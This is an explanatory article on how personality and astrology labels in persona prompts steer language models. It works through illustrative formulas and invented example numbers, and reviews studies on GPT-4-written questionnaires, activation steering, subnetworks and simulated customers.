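|---|---|---|
| No persona | Only the dilemma | The model's default answer |
| Irrelevant detail | "You live at house number 45." | Whether any extra detail changes the answer |
| Bare sign | "You are a Taurus." | The effect of the name |
| Description without a sign | "You are patient and avoid risks." | The effect of the traits |
| Sign with its own description | "You are a Taurus. You are patient and avoid risks." | What Yılmaz's kind of prompt does |
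| Sign with another sign's description | "You are a Taurus. You are restless and love risks." | Which one the model follows |
| Invented sign | "You are a Velmar." | The effect of an unfamiliar label |
| Invented sign with a description | "You are a Velmar. You are restless and love risks." | Whether the description needs a real sign |

The swapped descriptions matter most. Suppose that the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

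| Sign in the prompt | Bold description | Cautious description |
|---|---|---|
| Sagittarius | 90% action | 20% action |
| Taurus | 80% action | 10% action |

Changing Taurus to Sagittarius adds 10 percentage points whichever description the model gets, and changing the description adds 70. Yılmaz's prompts correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 80 points. You can't tell from those two cells alone how much of the gap comes from the name.

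You would also need to repeat the runs, but repeating ten dilemmas a hundred times is a poor substitute for writing more dilemmas. Suppose the effect of a sign varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of *d*, and a single measurement of it varies between runs with a standard deviation of *r*. With *Q* dilemmas and *n* runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(*d*²/*Q* + *r*²/(*Qn*))

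Running each dilemma more times shrinks only the second term. If *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.4, ten dilemmas run a hundred times each give a standard error of 0.096, while a hundred dilemmas run once each give 0.05 with a tenth as many answers.

The wording of the persona should vary too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common kinds of prompt from earlier research, including "You are a…", "Think of a…" and an imitation interview. A result that appears with only one of them is probably caused by the wording. "Yes" should be the cautious answer in half of the dilemmas, so that a model that tends to say yes doesn't look bold.

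With twelve signs and many dilemmas, some differences will appear by chance. Researchers can estimate how many by shuffling the signs in the results and repeating the analysis, much as Clearer Thinking did with people's star signs. They should also write down beforehand what they expect each sign to do. Libras are supposedly both fair-minded and indecisive, so without a prediction almost any answer could pass for typical Libra behaviour.

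## Why can a label that describes people badly still steer a model?

A label such as "INTJ" or "Virgo" can steer a model because the model was trained on what people write about INTJs and Virgos. This works even if those descriptions are wrong. Astrologers describe Virgos as tidy, so a model told to play a Virgo can write like a tidy person, even though real Virgos are no tidier than anyone else.

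### Where does the label get its meaning?

During training, a model reads type descriptions, horoscopes, forum jokes and advice columns, and learns which traits tend to appear near each label. From the rest of its training text, most of which never mentions types or signs, it learns how people with those traits talk. When a prompt contains the label, the model can combine the two. You can write this as

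p(text | label) = Σ p(text | traits) × p(traits | label)

where the sum runs over every possible combination of traits.

- p(text | label) is the probability that the model writes a particular reply when its prompt contains the label.
- p(traits | label) is how strongly the model connects a combination of traits with the label.
- p(text | traits) is how likely a character with those traits would be to give that reply.

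Only p(traits | label) depends on the typology. In a real population, this term is the share of INTJs who have each combination of traits. The model learns its version from writing about INTJs, and nobody corrects it against a survey. Some of the training text is by INTJs, which could make the model's version more accurate. But most people don't state their type when they post about their holidays, whereas a page describing the INTJ type repeats the label many times.

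The formula is a way to think about the model's behaviour, and the model doesn't literally work through a list of traits. The formula also assumes that the label affects the reply only through the traits, but an INTJ character might begin with "as an INTJ" or call itself "the Architect", the 16Personalities nickname for that type. Neither phrase follows from being strategic.

### How far can a label move the answer?

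Take the INTJ and a single trait, planning ahead, and suppose that every character is either a planner or an improviser. A user asks how to spend a free Saturday. Planners reply with a timetable 70% of the time and improvisers 20% of the time. In what the model has read, 90% of INTJs are planners. (All of these numbers are invented.) Then

p(timetable | INTJ) = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.65

Without a label, the model treats the two kinds of character as equally likely, and the probability is 0.45. The label raises it by 20 percentage points, to 0.65.

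Suppose that only 60% of real INTJs are planners. They would write a timetable 50% of the time, 5 points more than people in general. The difference the model produces is in the right direction but four times too big. Real Virgos are no more likely to be planners than anyone else, but if the model's training text describes them as planners as often as it does INTJs, the label steers the model just as well.

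| Label | Planners in the model's reading | Model writes a timetable | Planners among real people | Real people write a timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| INTJ | 90% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Virgo | 90% | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Velmar (an invented sign) | 50% | 45% | – | – |

With one trait, the effect of the label is the product of two differences:

(0.7 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20

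A label's effect on a reply depends on how much the trait matters for that reply and how strongly the model associates the label with the trait. If either is zero, the label does nothing. This fits the experiments fairly well. Models prompted with feeling types cooperate more in games because they associate feeling with kindness and kindness with cooperating. A type makes little difference on a Python problem because the problem has a right answer, so planners and improvisers should write much the same program.

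But a model can learn a stereotype without using it, as Mistral 7B did in 2024, so the formula applies only to models later trained to act on a persona prompt.

Stereotypes can also mislead a model when it has to guess somebody's type from their writing. *From Post To Personality* (2025) gives the example of an INTJ whom a model mistook for an INFP. The model paid most attention to words like "art" and "painting" and much less to "strategy" and "system", which the researchers blame on a stereotypical understanding of INFPs. In another example, the model correctly recognised an ENTP, known as "the Debater", while paying close attention to "problem" and "controversy". The researchers credit this to a nuanced understanding of personality, but it looks like the same habit with a luckier result. (Attention is only a rough guide to why a model gave an answer.)

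### What happened when GPT-4 wrote a test from an astrology book?

A model can correctly capture how traits go together in people and still associate the wrong traits with a label. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Hadassah Medical School ran an experiment that helps to separate the links between traits from the links between a label and its traits. Their paper, *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, appeared in *iScience* in August 2026.

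Researchers had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write two personality questionnaires, one from excerpts of the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and one from excerpts of an astrology textbook. Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*, a copy of the publisher's press release, gives "often suspects others' motives" as an example from the DSM-5 section on paranoid personality disorder. Six hundred people rated their agreement with the questionnaires' statements from 1 to 5 and also took a Big Five questionnaire.

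Before anyone had answered, GPT-4 predicted the average rating for each statement and how strongly the ratings of different statements would correlate, for example whether people who suspect others' motives also find it hard to trust them. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports the correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the real results.

| What GPT-4 predicted | DSM-5 questionnaire | Astrology questionnaire |
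|---|---|---|
| Average rating of each statement | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Correlations between statements | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The first pair of figures, which TechRadar calls "accuracy", are correlations, and a correlation doesn't measure how close the predictions were. If GPT-4 had guessed half a point too high for every statement, the correlation would still be 1. Average ratings are also fairly easy to predict, since most people will agree that they are kind and deny that they are cruel. The second row is more informative, because predicting it requires some idea of which traits occur together in the same person.

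The astrology book's statements described real traits, but the book sorted them into the wrong groups. Astrologers group Aries, Leo and Sagittarius together as fire signs, so if fire were a real kind of personality, people who agreed with one statement about a fire sign should have tended to agree with the others. Mostly they didn't, and their answers instead formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions. GPT-4's predictions matched the real correlations so well that it can't simply have followed the book's groups.

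GPT-4 has learned roughly how traits go together in people, and it can also describe what an astrologer believes about Leos. The prompt "You are a Leo" draws on its knowledge of astrology, and there is no reason for its knowledge of how traits go together to correct that.

According to the press release, the astrology questionnaire and the one written from a manual of mental disorders both predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five did. TechRadar says that the astrology one did worse on mental health, which would make sense given the other's source. Neither result would be evidence for astrology, because the participants rated how well each statement described them, and somebody who agrees that they are cheerful will probably report being happy, whatever their sign. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the astrology book was a "negative control", and expects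 that a book claiming to read personality from handwriting would work too.

The researchers also tried texts that weren't about personality, including a Bosch oven manual and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-4 still wrote statements like those in a personality test, though some were narrow or poorly connected. This suggests that part of what made the astrology questionnaire useful came from GPT-4 rather than the book.

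GPT-4 couldn't have looked up the answers, because the questionnaires were new and weren't online. When the team repeated the predictions, the results were much the same. But the predictions were about population averages, so they don't show that GPT-4 could predict a particular person's answers.

### Do models know which traits go together better than people do?

Some language models are better than individual people at predicting the correlation between people's answers to two personality statements. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 249 pairs of statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged", from an existing personality inventory based on about 125,000 people.

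The human predictors were 254 members of the public and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, from graduate students to professors. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024. The study also tested PersonalityMap, a specialised program trained on almost a million other pairs. It was made by Spark Wave, a company listed among the paper's affiliations.

| Predictor | Average error of one person or model | Correlation with the true values, using each group's median |
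|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

With an error of 0.11, a typical guess for a true correlation of 0.30 would be 0.19 or 0.41. Claude's average error was smaller than that of about 95% of the academics.

The ranking is different in the last column. For each pair, Schoenegger and colleagues took the middle guess of everyone in a group, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The public's middle guesses followed the true values more closely than either language model's. The researchers suspect that the models are good at judging how large such correlations usually are, while people are better at telling which pairs are more strongly related. Each model had only its own three attempts to combine, so it had less to gain from this method.

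The inventory is public, so the language models may have been trained on research that used it, which makes Monsa and colleagues' new statements a useful complement. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that models only repeat published results about personality.

But both studies are about what people say on questionnaires, and a persona prompt usually has to produce behaviour. A model may correctly predict that people who call themselves helpful also call themselves polite, but still get their behaviour wrong, as happened with the agreeable characters in the Milgram experiment. So p(text | traits) can reflect a stereotype too, even when the traits come from the Big Five.

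### Can researchers find traits inside a model?

If labels work through traits, something inside the model should correspond to those traits. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. You can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of a trait as a direction in that space. To find the direction for politeness, for example, you take the average of the activations from polite replies and subtract the average from rude ones.

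Researchers can then add this direction to the activations while the model writes, which may make it more polite even if the prompt doesn't mention politeness. This method is called activation steering. *Persona Vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, applied it to behavioural traits such as sycophancy.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, came closest to doing this for Myers-Briggs theory. They looked for Jung's four mental functions, each in an inward and an outward version, in three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

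1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, from Sancho Panza to Aladdin, using traits that people had given them in an online quiz.
2. The small models played these characters and answered a questionnaire about the eight functions.
3. For each function, the researchers picked the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. They averaged the activations from each group's answers to five open questions and subtracted one average from the other.
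4. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations, with no character in the prompt, and gave it the questionnaire again.

The last step changes the activations *A* to

*A* + *λ*‖*A*‖ × *u*/‖*u*‖

where *u* is the direction, the double bars mean length, and *λ* sets the strength. With *λ* = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as the original activations, and a negative *λ* pushes the model the other way.

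All eight scores changed in all three models, but mostly downwards. Llama's score for outward feeling was 81.6 out of 100 without steering, and the researchers could lower it to 39.7 but raise it only to 92.4. No score in any model rose by more than 10.8 points. The models already scored high on most functions, so those scores had limited room to rise. But Llama's highest score for inward intuition came when the researchers steered the model away from that function, which would be surprising if they had found the right direction.

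The test is also circular, much as it is when a prompted model takes a questionnaire, because the same questionnaire picked the characters and measured the result. Zai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether human readers would notice a difference in the steered model's writing. A direction may also be better for detecting a trait than for producing it, as Frising and Balcells (2026) found for the Big Five.

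The directions had some structure. The inward and outward versions of thinking lay close together, as did those of feeling, and the thinking pair pointed away from the feeling pair. The inward versions of sensing and intuition each pointed away from their outward versions. Jung likewise separated thinking and feeling from sensing and intuition. Zai and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence for Jung's theory. A model wrote the self-descriptions and models answered the questionnaire, so the structure could come from their training text, which includes Jung's ideas.

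### Is a type more than a list of traits?

A four-letter type might work like four separate adjectives, or the combination might mean something extra. Zai and colleagues tested a smaller version of this question with pairs of functions, such as inward thinking and outward intuition. For each pair, they found a direction using the characters with the highest and lowest total scores on both functions, then checked how much of it they could rebuild from the two single-function directions.

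In Llama, a pair's direction was mostly a combination of its two single directions, which accounted for about 85% of its squared length on average. The directions for two unrelated functions accounted for about 40%, which suggests that all the directions have something in common, perhaps how strongly a character expresses itself. The researchers interpret the remainder as structure that the single directions miss, but some of it may be noise, because each direction depends on only ten characters at each end, and different characters would give a slightly different direction.

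The evidence so far concerns functions and fictional characters. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, worked directly with the sixteen types, using the questions and answers for each type that Cui and colleagues had collected. They ran one type's examples through Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, and scored each parameter by multiplying its size by how active its input was. They then switched off the low-scoring parameters and kept the rest as that type's "subnetwork".

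| Dichotomy | Average difference between the two sides' subnetworks |
|---|---|
| E/I | 1.34% |
| T/F | 1.08% |
| J/P | 0.76% |
| S/N | 0.75% |

The term "subnetwork" may be misleading because the differences are small. The introvert and extravert subnetworks share nearly all their parameters. Some types were almost impossible to tell apart. In one of the last layers, the activations for INFJ and INFP had a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and attempts to switch the model between those two types failed.

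Ye and colleagues argue that personas already exist inside the model and that pruning uncovers them. That is probably right in the sense that the model was trained on text about introverts. But the researchers chose the parameters using examples written to illustrate each type, so the results show which parts of the model respond to typical INFJ text, not what the four letters do by themselves.

*Personality Latents* (2026) uses text by real people. Its method learns a numerical summary of each person from their writing, then uses that summary to steer a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The training used no type labels. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether the summaries could be used to predict people's types. Given the summaries of one thinking type and one feeling type, a simple program would correctly identify which was which 74% of the time. The figure was 69% for E/I,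 65% for J/P and 64% for S/N, compared with 50% for guessing.

Real people's writing therefore contains some information about their types, with T/F again the easiest to detect. But none of the ten largest differences between people in the summaries was significantly related to any of the four letters. Type is a faint pattern in how people write, but it may be the only information the model has about a character assigned a type.

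No published study seems to have used a model's activations to test whether a bare label works through traits. You could record the activations after "You are an INTJ" and "You are an ESFP", and compare the difference with directions found from plain descriptions of the traits. If the label works through traits, most of the difference should lie along those directions, and removing them should remove most of the label's effect on behaviour. Any remaining effect would be specific to the label, such as a habit of mentioning Jung. The same test would work for "You are a Virgo".

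### Can a typed character stand in for a real customer?

Suppose a shop wants to know how ISFJs will react to its new sales chatbot. It could prompt a model to act as an ISFJ and have it talk to the chatbot. If the simulated customer is polite, cautious and loyal, as Myers-Briggs theory predicts, that confirms only that the model has learned the theory. The traits came from p(traits | label), which the model learned from descriptions of ISFJs.

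The salesperson study by Cheng and colleagues shows how easily this can go wrong. ChatGPT generated the customers, Llama 2 played both salesperson and customer, and GPT-4 rated the conversations. All three models may have learned the same stereotypes.

The introduction to Cheng and colleagues' paper misstates the most quoted result. It gives the salesperson's success rate as 82.7% with extraverts and 62.1% with judging customers, but the results table shows that these figures are GPT-4's ratings of how natural the conversations sounded. The actual success rates were much lower and closer together.

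| Customer's letter | Naturalness rating | Sales success | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 82.7% | 42.0% | 12.1 |
| I | 80.4% | 40.4% | 14.4 |
| S | 72.3% | 44.0% | 13.6 |
| N | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| T | 69.1% | 38.0% | 13.7 |
| F | 74.3% | 36.0% | 11.0 |
| J | 62.1% | 40.0% | 13.4 |
| P | 74.3% | 46.0% | 14.2 |

With 50 conversations per letter and a true success rate of 42%, the standard error is

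√(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. If the letter made no difference at all, you would expect a gap of about 20 points between the highest and lowest of eight such rates. The real gap was 14. The success rates therefore give no reason to think that the customers' personalities mattered.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless explain the differences by type. They say that intuitive and perceiving customers are easier to guide, probably because they are open and adaptable. They also cite higher success rates for feeling customers, who actually had the lowest success rate of all. And they say that intuitive, perceiving and feeling customers need fewer turns, although perceiving customers took slightly more than judging ones. The theory seems to have influenced how the researchers read the numbers.

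A clearer difference was that the salesperson decided to stay on the same topic 40% of the time with perceiving customers and 31% with judging ones (p = 0.013). Four dichotomies and three outcomes made 12 comparisons, however, and if these were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The naturalness ratings also varied between letters more than chance differences between conversations would explain. But with only ten characters per letter, a few awkwardly written profiles could have lowered the average for judging customers.

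The sample conversations show Llama 2's rather stereotyped portrayals of sensing and intuitive people. A sensing customer asks where to go for dinner and wants "good food and a nice atmosphere". An intuitive customer talks at length about stargazing and how tiny we are in the grand scheme of things. Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence of how personality shapes conversation, but it doesn't show how real people of either type talk.

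A label can also bring in details that nobody asked for. All 80 customers were between 21 and 50 years old, and a quarter of them worked in professional, scientific or technical jobs. Cheng and colleagues say they let ages and jobs vary naturally, but a shop with retired customers would learn nothing about them from this group. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models write personas from answers to personality questionnaires, and found that the models built biases into the personas' demographic details.

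The study of real and imaginary managers found some truth in stereotypes of the types, so a simulated customer with an assigned type might also get the direction of a difference right. But it would probably exaggerate the difference and leave out the variety within each type. In people, most of the variation in agreeableness is among those with the same T/F letter, and a model loses that variation if it makes every feeling customer warm and every thinking customer cool.

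Simulated customers prompted with Myers-Briggs types can still be useful for testing software. A developer might want to know whether a sales chatbot can cope with somebody who is curt or somebody who keeps changing the subject. The customers only need to differ from each other for this test, so it doesn't matter whether real sensing types are curt.

### Does it help to interview real people first?

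Researchers can also give the model a person's own words instead of a label. For *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 357 people online with 32 questions designed to bring out personality. For instance, they asked people to describe a moment when art had inspired them, because asking directly whether they value art tends to get a "yes" or "no". The interviews took 34 minutes on average.

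Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, each received a person's transcript and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The models' answers correlated with the person's own at an average of 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model. In an earlier trial of the questions, doctoral students who rated people's personalities from transcripts reached 0.36. The participants were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the models seem no worse than trained readers.

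Wang and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, their shorter interviews did about as well as the life interviews of about two hours used by Park and colleagues (2024). The shorter interviews had lower correlations for neuroticism (0.63 against 0.68) and conscientiousness (0.46 against 0.52), but higher ones for the other three traits. Leaving out any single question hardly affected how well the model predicted conscientiousness, so the information seems to be spread across the whole interview.

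They also tested whether a simulated crowd resembles a real one by comparing three sets of simulated people with 1,559 human participants. One set used the interviews, another used short profiles from a collection of casual dialogues, and the third used lists of adjectives for a high or low level of one trait. The adjectives are the closest of the three to a Myers-Briggs trait description.

All three methods matched the average scores about equally well, but they differed in the spread of scores. With GPT-4o, the short profiles produced simulated people who clustered near the middle, while the adjectives pushed many of them to the extremes. The simulated people based on interviews had the most lifelike spread. The careful design of the questions may have contributed less to this than the 357 real people who answered them, since real people already differ from each other in realistic ways.

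Interviews don't remove the stereotypes completely. Wang and colleagues also asked the models how often each person did various things at work, such as helping colleagues or wasting the employer's supplies. Except for openness, personality traits were mostly related to these answers in the same direction as in the human data, but the links were often too strong. In one published example, a simulated employee says that they never waste supplies because they value responsibility and conscientiousness, though a real person with those values may still waste supplies. The interview gave the model better information about the person's traits, but the model still had to infer behaviour from stereotypes about people with those traits.

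In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) make a similar point about simulated samples in general. They argue that besides giving plausible scores, simulated answers must vary as much as people's do and show the same links between traits. Comparing GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian students led them to advise caution.

Interviews could also provide a fairer test of Myers-Briggs theory than typed characters do. Researchers could interview people whose type they know, remove any mention of type from the transcripts, and have a model predict what each person will do in a shop, both with and without being told their type. They could then compare the predictions with what the same people do when they shop. If the predictions were more accurate with the type, it would have added something true about the person, but if the simulated ISFJs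 only became more alike, it would have added the stereotype.
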